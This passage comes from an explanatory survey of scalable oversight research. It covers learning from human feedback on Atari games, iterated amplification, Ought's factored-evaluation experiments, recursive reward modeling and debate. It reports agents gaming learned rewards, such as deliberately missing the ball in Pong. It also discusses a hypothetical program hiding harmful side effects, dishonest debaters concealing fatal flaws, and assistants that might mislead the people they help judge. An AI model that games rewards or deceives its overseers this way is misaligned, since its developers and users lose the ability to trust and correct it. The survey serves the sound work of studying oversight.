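Continued feedback closes a loophole only if the person recognizes the bad behavior, and in some games people's judgments were the problem. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the agent failed at Qbert with human feedback because short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. When a program compared clips using the true score instead, the agent's performance eventually came close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the task could be learned from clips of that length.

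Later evidence partly supports their explanation. Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human judgments of Qbert missed small differences within a clip, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, but agreed well with the game score over longer stretches of play. With demonstrations, their agent did about as well from human comparisons as from the program's, so people's difficulty with short clips did not rule out learning Qbert from their judgments.

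In other games, the problem was that people judged clips by something other than the score. Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators for Pong and Breakout prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. An agent could then sometimes gain by missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the agent became passive. They also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the agent then tended to get stuck repeating behavior that made no progress.

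The same habit had worked well in Enduro, where rewarding progress toward overtaking helped the agent learn to overtake. In both cases people were trying to help, but their hints sometimes changed the goal. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that annotators also gave the wrong answer 5 to 10 percent of the time. These random mistakes mattered less, with little effect in most games, though they substantially hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

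Researchers can spot a bad answer in Atari relatively easily by checking the game score. They can't do this for tasks without a score, which is where the method is supposed to be useful.

### What the researchers said it was for

Christiano and colleagues wanted to address tasks whose goals are complex, poorly defined or hard to specify. Their method had to work when people can recognize a task done well but may not be able to demonstrate it. It also had to work with non-expert teachers, scale to large problems and use little of people's time. Early in the paper, they connected this to safety, writing that communicating our actual objectives to AI agents would be a significant step toward addressing concerns about misalignment.

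Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that Riad Akrour and others had already trained agents on human preferences with the same basic approach, but on much simpler problems and by asking people to compare whole attempts at a task. By using short clips instead, Christiano's team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Their main claim was to have provided the first evidence that such techniques could scale economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning.

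Their long-term aim was to make learning from human preferences no harder than learning from a score computed by a program, so that powerful systems could serve complex human values instead of simple goals. An amplified overseer would need a learner like this. But the paper does not propose using AI systems to help the person compare clips, nor does it explain what to do when the person cannot judge them. The future work it lists is greater efficiency and a wider range of tasks.

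In their announcements, OpenAI and DeepMind claimed a little more about safety but no more about amplification. OpenAI called removing the need for hand-written goal functions "one step towards building safe AI systems" and said that it and DeepMind planned to keep working together on long-term safety. DeepMind stressed that a person can spot and correct undesired behavior during training. It named two next steps, reducing the amount of feedback and letting people give feedback in natural language.

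Amodei gave his own assessment of the paper a few weeks later, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He related it to two of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, reward hacking and scalable supervision, and called it "one little bit of progress". He said that the method still had to scale and that people would not want AI systems to trick them. He also said that some colleagues regarded the paper as ordinary machine learning and could not see how it related to far more capable AI. He answered that the team would write another paper and explain how one led to the other.

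Amodei did not describe that path in the interview, and the reason he gave in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* does not involve amplification either. He worried that researchers might reach human-level AI with little experience of specifying complex goals, and he wanted work on specifying them to keep up with the rest of machine learning.

Christiano had already described the amplification loop in 2016, but the paper does not mention it. A reader in June 2017 would therefore have learned about the longer plan from his blog and talks. Seventeen months later, Leike and colleagues cited both the 2017 work and the Atari follow-up as prototypes in their paper on recursive reward modeling.

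## How would reward learning fit into iterated amplification?

In iterated amplification, a person and several copies of an AI system answer questions together, and the system then learns from the result. It can do this through reward learning, using a reward model trained on the assisted person's judgments. In the first experiments, published in October 2018, Christiano and colleagues instead trained the system to copy the answers, though they suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward.

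### The training procedure

Let $H$ be the human expert and $X$ the system in training. The composite $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ consists of $H$ and several copies of $X$. To answer a question, $H$ asks a copy of $X$ a subquestion, reads the reply, and repeats this a fixed number of times before writing a final answer. $X$ then learns to give that answer when it sees only the original question. Christiano had proposed this loop in ALBA, except that here $X$ trains continuously instead of in separate rounds.

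A person could not answer every question needed for training. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a second network, the human predictor $H'$, which imitates only $H$'s share of the work: choosing subquestions and combining the replies. They expected this to take much less data than learning whole tasks. Four processes run in parallel:

1. $H$ answers some questions with the help of $X$, and a program records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
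2. $H'$ learns from these records to predict what $H$ would ask and conclude.
3. $H'$ takes over $H$'s role and answers many more questions with copies of $X$.
4. $X$ learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to produce the answers from process 3 directly.

At the start $X$ replies at random, so $H$ can answer only questions that need no help. $X$ learns to imitate those answers. Copies of $X$ can then answer the easy parts of slightly harder questions, which lets $H$ answer the full questions, and $X$ learns from those answers too. $H$ has to keep supplying new records because $H'$ must learn how $H$ responds to $X$'s replies as they improve.

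AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, trains in a similar way. It searches through possible moves, and its network learns to pick the moves that the search favored. But the rules of the game determine who won, and amplification has no such outside score. The only standard for a good answer is the way $H$ splits questions and combines the replies, so if $H$ does this badly, $X$ learns to do it badly.

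### A worked example

One of the experimental tasks concerns permutations. A permutation is like a shuffle that always moves the card in a given position to the same new position. Write $\sigma(x)$ for where the card in position $x$ goes after one shuffle, and $\sigma^k(x)$ for where it is after $k$ shuffles. The task is to find $\sigma^k(x)$. Christiano and colleagues split it by halving:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

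Suppose $H$ wants to know where the top card of a five-card deck will be after 64 shuffles. $H$ asks one copy of $X$ where the card is after 32 shuffles, then asks another where a card starting from there would be after 32 more. Each question is split in half again, through 16, 8, 4 and 2, until six halvings leave only single shuffles, which $H$ can look up. The table lists the answers starting with a single shuffle, and each later row comes from applying the row above it twice.

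| Number of shuffles | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 64 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After 32 shuffles the top card is in position 5, and a card in position 5 moves to position 4 after another 32. The answer is 4.

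If $H$ delegated every question all the way down, this one would lead to 126 others, 64 of them about single shuffles. That is no faster than shuffling the deck 64 times. Amplification avoids this work by going down only one level at a time. Once $X$ can answer questions about 32 shuffles directly, $H$ needs just two replies from it. $X$ learns from questions and final answers, so it doesn't have to reproduce the halving and may learn a quite different method that treats the problem as a whole. The experiment itself used permutations of up to 64 elements and powers up to the 63rd, which takes five halvings.

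Mistakes accumulate when answers build on earlier answers. Suppose $X$ has a 1 percent chance of miscopying each answer, at every level, and that mistakes never cancel out. An answer about 64 shuffles depends on two about 32, each of which depends on two about 16, and so on, so $X$ would be right only 53 percent of the time ($0.99^{63}$). $X$ therefore has to become very accurate at one level before the next is much use. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in training, where the composite was always slightly less accurate than $X$ had been one level down.

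EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, later found a steeper decline in accuracy when it gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. When GPT-3 worked through them one step at a time, it got 66 percent right with one level of nesting, 39 percent with two and 17 percent with three. When it answered directly, it got 15, 4 and 2 percent, so splitting the problems helped at every depth.

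### What the 2018 experiment found

The other four tasks were evaluating a variable defined by a chain of earlier ones, summing a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the shortest route through a network, and finding the labeled point in a branching structure. In all five tasks, a hand-written program replaced the person and supplied the subquestions.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved the tasks almost as quickly, using between 6,000 calls to the decomposition program (for the chained variables) and 24,000 (for the shortest routes). It needed about twice as much computation per question, because $X$ and $H'$ had to generate the answers before $X$ could learn from them.

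The two sets of figures count different things. Amplification also trained $X$ on a huge number of answers, but the networks produced these, and the expert contributed little. The number of expert decisions is the important figure if the expert is a person. At five minutes each, 24,000 decisions would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, while ten million answers would take more than 400 years.

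$H'$ therefore saves labor much as the reward model did in the 2017 experiments, but it learns how the expert breaks a question into parts instead of how people judge finished behavior.

Because the decomposer was a program, the experiment gives no evidence that people can split up interesting real-world questions, or that a network could learn how they do it. Christiano and colleagues stated both limits. They also expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, since predicting what a person would ask might take a high-quality language model. The experiment was also simpler because the training questions already covered every subquestion the program would ask. For real tasks, developers would have to build such a collection, and if it had gaps, $X$ would have to answer questions it had not been trained on.

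### Putting a reward model in the loop

The experiment showed that a system trained to copy an amplified overseer can learn without an outside score and stay stable while the overseer changes. Christiano and colleagues listed supervised learning as one of their simplifications, and wrote that in many important applications they "suspect" they would learn a reward function from $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ and train $X$ to maximize it.

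They did not spell out a procedure, but their own example of a city choosing between two transit designs, combined with the 2017 method, suggests how one would run:

1. $X$ drafts two plans for the transit system.
2. A person compares them with the help of copies of $X$. One copy estimates what each plan would cost, another looks at which neighborhoods it would serve badly, and others search for risks. They can split these questions further, for example by separating construction from maintenance. The person weighs the findings and picks a plan.
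3. A reward model learns to predict these choices, just as it learned from choices between video clips.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts $X$ to draft plans that the reward model scores highly. The improved $X$ also provides better help with the next comparisons.

The comparisons would have to continue throughout training, because policies trained against a frozen reward model in the Atari experiments sometimes learned undesirable behavior. $H'$ could still make some of the comparisons in the person's place. The system would then contain two learned models, one of how the person investigates a plan and one of the person's verdict, and errors in either would affect what $X$ learns.

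Copying is simpler, but according to *What we do and why* (2019) by Ought, a nonprofit that ran experiments on dividing up mental work, demonstrations are an incomplete way to train any agent that can't reproduce them exactly. If $X$ can't match the composite's transit plan, it will produce something a little different, and the composite's plan alone doesn't show which differences matter. Moving a bus stop by one street may be harmless, while leaving out the depot ruins the plan. A judge who compares two flawed attempts gives $X$ that information. Judging also leaves $X$ free to find better plans than the composite's.

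That freedom is also a danger, because a system that maximizes a person's approval isn't guaranteed to be as trustworthy as the person. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, written in March 2018 and later published with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky (2018) was most interested in exact imitation, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. He gave the example of a program that developers reward for solving Rubik's cubes. They can check that it solves them in few moves, but it might also manipulate the computer's memory to transmit phone signals, and no test of its cube-solving would reveal this.

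But he didn't think exact imitation was realistic. It is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't tell apart from a historical master's than to build one that beats him. By the same reasoning, an AI that could imitate people perfectly would have to be more capable than they are, and developers would need to have made it safe already. The guarantee may not hold if the imitation is looser.

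Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He hoped to catch hidden side effects through "informed oversight", in which a smarter overseer has insight into the agent's thinking, much as he had suggested in 2016 for the forged picture. Developers would also need a way to find situations where an agent was likely to behave badly. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. The October experiment tested neither, since its answers were short and a program could check them.

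Yudkowsky also recalled Christiano's earlier suggestion of training a million predictors and using their disagreements to weed out dishonest ones. Christiano had since lost confidence in that idea. He agreed that running a million times slower than competitors was unacceptable, and thought that even ten times slower would almost certainly be too slow. The toy experiment's doubled computation is well within that limit, but it doesn't include the computation needed for informed oversight.

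### Can people split real tasks into parts?

Whether $X$ copies the composite or trains on its judgments, the composite has to be better than $X$ alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that this is a modest requirement. If ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, $X$ still has something to learn. The copies can work one after another, so they can handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and they have no office politics or conflicting incentives to manage. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite all these difficulties.

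Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison held for work that depends on deep understanding. He imagined a system of workers who each exist for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can master algebra by the evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. The workers might follow rules that together amount to a mind that understands calculus. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. However good their intentions, the workers couldn't steer the result, because none of them would know what the calculation was for.

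Christiano replied that he was not assuming a system is aligned because its parts are. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, and he wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them in ways that increased their ability without introducing any. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that amplification would then have failed. He thought the disagreement was about how far mental work can be divided, and proposed looking for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different outcomes.

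Whether work can be divided this way may depend on the size of the pieces. One reader commented below the post that large teams of scientists working for a week each could plausibly reproduce any intellectual progress people have made, because a week is long enough to absorb what predecessors found and then add to it. The reader doubted that any number of ten-minute shifts could do the same. Amplification favors short shifts because developers can collect many more examples of ten minutes' work than of a week's.

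*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, an earlier critique, criticized ALBA for resting on plausibility arguments, which give researchers little to act on. In its discussion, Christiano replied that he was aiming for plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence. Ought set out to gather some of that evidence with human participants.

### Ought's experiments

In its Factored Cognition project, Ought (2018) asked whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who doesn't know the whole problem. At first, participants split up a task, delegated the parts and assembled an answer. Any interesting task turned out to need an extremely large tree of subtasks. In March 2019, Ought had participants instead split up the evaluation of answers that experts had already produced. It reasoned that checking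 an answer is often easier than producing one, and that there is no point in rebuilding from small pieces an ability that experts already have. The change also brought the experiments closer to reward learning, because the outcome was now a preference between two answers.

In the 2019 design, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read only 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts who had read the whole review each gave an answer, one honest and the other false but plausible. Neither could lie about quotations from the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each one started a new round in which a different judge, under the same limit, chose between the experts' replies.

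Ought reported that it had not yet shown that this worked reliably. One tree ran for more than two months and grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants without producing an answer. To get any results, Ought had the experts agree to explore just one path through the tree. It had also hoped that players would discover good questioning strategies by trying to win, but many of the strategies they found worked only for this game.

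The next experiment was simpler and produced numbers. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's movie reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of quotations and, in the longer version, intermediate claims. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each participant saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. Ought (2020) analyzed 2,722 of these judgments, covering 49 claims:

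| What judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, intermediate claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The 100 percent in the top row comes from just two accepted claims. With the longest arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

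These results are a best case, because the researchers chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of cutoffs made a large difference. With a different pair, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true and overall accuracy was 59 percent, not far above guessing. Amplification depends most on longer arguments doing better than shorter ones, and the experiment could not establish that they did. Ought also noted that its employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited short arguments.

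The mistakes bear more directly on whether thinking can be divided. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were adults, but only through scattered details, such as one character's college degree, so no short quotation could correct the impression. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a critic may convey admiration over a whole paragraph without expressing it in any one sentence. In both cases, cutting the text into pieces lost information that the whole text contained.

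A reward model trained on such judgments would repeat the errors. Ought cared most about avoiding false acceptances. It suggested using larger trees and allowing rebuttals to explain flaws in words, but had not tried either.

Ought does not appear to have published the follow-up. Evans (2020) announced the results to alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's work, later replied that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent. The later posts on Ought's list are about forecasting and then Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarizes academic papers.

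A test with two levels of argument about movie reviews is too small to refute the idea that people can divide up hard thinking. But supporters had expected better evidence by then. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a defender of the proposal, apparently Christiano, predicted that within one to two years there would be good demonstrations that people could break down a task like designing Hessian-free optimization. Two years later, the same writer reported reasonable progress on easier problems, but said it had been much slower than he had hoped.

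## How was recursive reward modeling meant to reach tasks no person can judge?

In recursive reward modeling, developers train an agent on human judgments and then use it to help people judge a more capable agent. Leike and colleagues proposed this in November 2018 for tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. The method requires that judging the result of a task stay easier than doing the task, even as tasks get harder. It can also fail if mistakes build up from one agent to the next, or if an assistant misleads the person it is supposed to help.

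### One agent helps judge the next

Leike and colleagues give three cases where ordinary reward modeling stops working: machine code is too technical for most people to judge, a folded protein is too complex, and a new gene released into an ecosystem may take years to show its effects.

The recursive procedure begins with ordinary reward modeling, in which a person, $H$, judges the behavior of a first agent, $A_1$. In each later step $k$, the previous agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the person evaluate what $A_k$ produces, and the reward model for $A_k$ learns from the assisted judgments:

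$$A_1 = \mathrm{Train}(H), \qquad A_k = \mathrm{Train}(H \text{ with help from } A_{k-1}).$$

$A_{k-1}$ might help the person by looking up background information, summarizing a large amount of data, solving a smaller problem that the person has split off, or interpreting what is going on inside $A_k$'s network. $A_{k-1}$'s task differs from the one $A_k$ is learning. If $A_k$ is learning to design bridges, for example, $A_{k-1}$ might estimate how much load a design can carry.

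Training the agents one after another is easiest to describe, but Leike and colleagues thought it might make more sense in practice to train them together, so that each assistant practices on the kind of work it will have to assess. The agents could also share parts of a network or be copies of a single agent.

### Judging a novel in two levels

One of the paper's examples is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. If a novel is 100,000 words long and a person reads 250 words a minute, comparing two novels takes more than 13 hours. Making 5,500 comparisons, the number that contractors supplied for each Atari game in 2017, would take about 73,000 hours.

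Leike and colleagues propose an assistant that summarizes the plot, describes how the characters develop, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. If its reports cut each comparison to half an hour, the total falls to 2,750 hours. They do not spell out how people would train the assistant beyond saying that it too would learn by reward modeling. The feedback could work like this:

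| | Level 1: the assistant | Level 2: the novelist |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent produces | Summaries and checks of a text | A whole novel |
| What the person compares | Two summaries of the same chapter | Two novels |
| What the person relies on | Reading the chapter | The assistant's summaries and checks |
| What the choice trains | The assistant's reward model | The novelist's reward model |

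A person can judge the assistant without help because most educated people could do its job themselves. Each part of the job concerns one aspect of the book and requires far less writing than a novel.

A patient reader could judge the novel without help too, so the assistance in that example mainly saves time. In the paper's other example, an agent runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent reviews whether the experiments were sound, whether the text reflects the results and whether the finding is new. Someone outside the field could not check any of this alone. Leike and colleagues observe that peer reviewers routinely assess research with much less effort than it takes to produce. But peer reviewers are experts, so the feedback that trains the reviewing agent must also come from experts, or from people helped by further assistants.

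Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a company in which each manager evaluates only their own staff, with help from other teams. Such a company can do work that nobody in it could evaluate alone. The user is involved at every level, teaching employees their jobs, teaching managers how to assess them, and giving instructions to the chief executive. As levels are added, users do a smaller share of the evaluation and leave more details to agents they have come to trust.

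The person also has to divide the evaluation so that the parts cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether a plot is original, the novelist can earn a high reward by copying an existing book, as with the forged picture in Christiano's 2016 discussion of reward engineering. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. People could also judge the list by real-world outcomes, though that would often be slow.

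### What the scheme takes for granted

Leike and colleagues base recursive reward modeling on the same two assumptions as ordinary reward modeling. The first is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning systems have already learned other concepts nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. They acknowledge that networks perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data and that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool them, but they don't think these problems contradict the assumption.

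The second is that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing the right behavior. The recursive version also needs this because $A_{k-1}$ must be able to help with evaluation before $A_k$ exists. If assessing a novel were as hard as writing one, developers training an agent to write novels would already need another agent just as capable.

"Easier" could mean requiring less labor or fewer insights. Leike and colleagues also give it a more formal meaning, taken from the 2018 paper on debate.

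### Debate and alternating quantifiers

Irving and colleagues proposed a scheme in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Two copies of the same network can play both sides. To save human time, a reward model trained on human verdicts would judge most debates. After training, users need only the answer, not the debate.

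Suppose Alice and Bob debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, in which each side picks its most damaging reply, and the result is evidence about all the arguments they didn't make. This works only if, as Irving and colleagues claim, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

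They describe the power of such a game using two symbols from logic, $\exists$ ("there is") and $\forall$ ("for every"). Let $H$ be the judge and $q$ the question:

| Formula | Meaning in the vacation example | Form of training |
|---|---|---|
| $H(q)$ | The person answers alone | Supervised learning |
| $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | There is a destination that the person approves | Reinforcement learning |
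| $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | There is a destination that the person approves whatever the opponent replies | Debate with two statements |

Each further statement adds another symbol, alternating between the two. If the judge can do only calculations whose running time grows at a moderate (polynomial) rate with the size of the question, a single proposal covers NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A debate of polynomial length covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

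A weak judge can settle a large question, such as how many primes there are below 1,024. The correct count is 172, but suppose Alice claims 173. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 up. The first figure is right, so her opponent, Bob, challenges the second, and Alice has to split that half in turn. After ten halvings they are arguing about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

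Leike and colleagues use the same symbols for recursive reward modeling. Agent $A_2$ proposes a behavior $x$, and $A_1$ responds with assistance $y$. The person uses $y$ to judge $x$, which trains $A_2$, and judges how well $y$ helps with $x$, which trains $A_1$. Each level adds another alternation. Leike and colleagues argue that evaluating behavior is often easier than producing it, because most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. They also argue that the recursive scheme might cover a very wide range of tasks, because nearly every formal statement that mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternations.

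The comparison fits some assistants better than others. "For every $y$" means that the proposal must withstand every possible objection, so $A_1$ has to find a fatal one if it exists. A critic rewarded for exposing serious flaws comes close to this role, but a summarizer does not, because an accurate summary of a novel can leave out the one scene that ruins the book.

Irving and colleagues stressed that their results were analogies, and that they did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. The analogies are also open to disagreement. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) wrote that recursive reward modeling reaches only NP, while a later version of debate reaches the much larger class NEXP, though he added that the practical difference might be very small.

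The debate paper's only reported experiment involved no people. A small network had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It got 59.4 percent right when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them and the dishonest player had to commit to its false answer in advance. Leike and colleagues called this promising but asked whether debate would work beyond claims that are easy to check, and whether people could judge debaters more skilled than themselves at persuasion and deception.

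### A form of iterated amplification

The person working with $A_{k-1}$ is the amplified overseer of iterated amplification, and $A_k$ is the fast system, trained by reward modeling. Leike and colleagues therefore called their scheme an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of supervised or imitation learning.

Leike and colleagues distinguished recursive reward modeling from training a system to imitate an expert's reasoning. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might first ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops and households store them. An imitating system learns to take those steps. In recursive reward modeling, a person would instead look at a finished estimate and have an assistant check, say, the population figure. The person still has to divide up the evaluation but doesn't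 have to show how to reach the answer. Leike and colleagues expected the imitating system to be easier to interpret and trust, but thought it might be too expensive to compete, depending on how good the expert's reasoning was and whether judging an answer to the task was easier than producing one.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the proposal was simply part of Christiano's research agenda, since Christiano had already described applying reward modeling recursively. Leike answered that he was "not entirely sure". While developing the idea, his team had taken amplification to mean something quite different, which they eventually called the imitation of expert reasoning after consulting Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought. By the time of the discussion, he understood amplification so broadly that it included debate and even AlphaGo, and he couldn't easily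 say what it excluded.

Christiano replied that iterated amplification was a very general framework with two parts, a way to make an agent more capable and a way to train an efficient agent from a strong expert. For the second part, he usually had semi-supervised reinforcement learning in mind, as in 2016. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fit the framework, though as he understood it, DeepMind's researchers had arrived at it mostly independently. He didn't consider debate an obvious instance of it, but he and Irving believed that debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail.

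"Iterated amplification" is a broad term, which matters when people argue about whether the plan works. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike observed that most people used the term for the version based on imitation. Many objections to that version therefore did not apply directly to recursive reward modeling, because imitation does not take advantage of evaluation being easier than doing the task.

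### Do mistakes build up?

Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether small mistakes by $A_{k-1}$ lead to larger ones in $A_k$. Suppose there are five levels, the assisted judgments at each level have a 95 percent chance of containing no serious mistake, and a serious mistake at any level makes every level above it unsound. The chance that all five levels are sound is $0.95^5$, or 77 percent. If the people and assistants at each level catch four out of five mistakes, the failure rate per level drops from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance that all five are sound rises to $0.99^5$, or 95 percent.

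Leike and colleagues hoped for this kind of correction, and suggested using groups of agents that check one another or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If errors stay within bounds, they wrote, one could argue by mathematical induction that every agent in the hierarchy is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce an aligned successor. But induction requires the second step to hold every time. If it holds only 95 percent of the time, the probability that every agent is aligned falls with each level.

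The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. Copies of one network tend to miss the same things, so a second copy may catch far fewer than four in five of the first copy's mistakes. Training also pushes $A_k$ toward whatever earns the highest reward. If the plot assistant tends to overlook contradictions in subplots, the novelist can write careless subplots without losing reward, and a small weakness in the assistant becomes a regular fault in the next agent.

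In 2022 Leike described a way to keep the process based on human judgment. People would evaluate each assistance task separately, then use that assistance to evaluate the larger task. He also wanted supervision to continue after deployment, so that a highly capable system always had some chance of being reviewed. Checking everything would quickly require a lot of human work. If each evaluation relies on five assistance tasks and each of those relies on five more, fully checking one result takes 31 human judgments. Reviewing a random sample would take less work and still let developers estimate how often each kind of assistance goes wrong.

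### Is judging easier than doing?

Examples that support the assumption are easy to find. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei cites sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build although anyone can quickly see whether it works. But a visitor who sees that the site works still cannot tell whether it stores passwords safely.

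An assistant is meant to help with the second kind of question. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example of a large program full of subtle bugs. People are bad at finding bugs, but they can much more easily check a possible bug that a model points out.

Leike's 2022 essay offers many other cases, including sports, smartphones and job performance. Its most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet Leike reports that two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77 percent of decisions. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have agreed on about 62.5 percent, so the reviews contained real information but were a noisy signal to train on.

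Leike also gave counterexamples. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given scrawl is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Without laboratory equipment, shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label claims, and the market is full of poor products.

His other cases come closer to what an AI assistant would face. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will miss it. Reviewers who suspect that code is malicious can't safely run it to see what it does. Writing new code may then be easier than finding the flaw, since no general procedure can determine how every program will behave (Rice's theorem).

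John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the assumption that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that this intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Examples from that class can't show how common such problems are. One reply in the online discussion was that a judge doesn't have to settle every case. A customer who wants a program that eventually stops can reject one that nobody can prove will stop and ask for another.

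In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. He argues that if checking work is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost anything. A critic responded that Christiano claimed only that checking is easier than producing, so both could still be hard. Recursive reward modeling needs more than this weaker claim. Evaluation has to be easier than production for the next level to be possible, and the assisted judgments also have to be accurate enough to train on. Finding the flaws in an economic policy may take half the effort of designing it and still be too hard for any person, even with the help of the available assistants.

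In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano made the dispute more precise with experiments in which people debated physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false. The honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, whereas Bob won the earlier game about counting primes because he knew which half was wrong.

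Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. They concluded that they had been "overly optimistic" in hoping to check enormous arguments by following one path through each, and that the problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate. The theoretical results had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the mistake.

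Leike replied in 2022 that they had not shown how the problem would arise in recursive reward modeling. An assistant could explain to a person why a test for primes works, and the person could then accept the test's result without seeing any factors. He conceded that his scheme would work poorly on tasks where evaluating a result is no easier than producing it. The case he took most seriously was a system with knowledge it can't explain. It might predict accurately how a drug will affect the body, while people and their assistants could neither follow its reasoning nor detect a side effect that takes decades to appear.

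In such cases Leike would discard the work. If an agent writes code that depends on a number being prime and can't show that it is, the assistant points out the gap and the developers discard the code, whether or not the number is prime. This protects them when the assistant notices the gap, but they also lose any good work they discard. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had wanted aligned agents to have no penalty in cost or performance, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones, but repeatedly discarding good work creates such a penalty.

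The 2018 paper asked for methods that would keep working for agents with superhuman performance across a wide variety of domains. In 2022, Leike narrowed the goal. He wrote that recursive reward modeling would not scale indefinitely and only had to scale far enough for people to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. Extra cost would matter less for those systems, he argued, because they would not compete in a market.

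### When an assistant has aims of its own

The assistants described so far are honest but sometimes mistaken. Leike and colleagues recognized that an agent might not behave as intended even if its reward function is correct, because training may stop too early or the agent may never explore the better options. In a recursive scheme, that agent then helps judge its successor.

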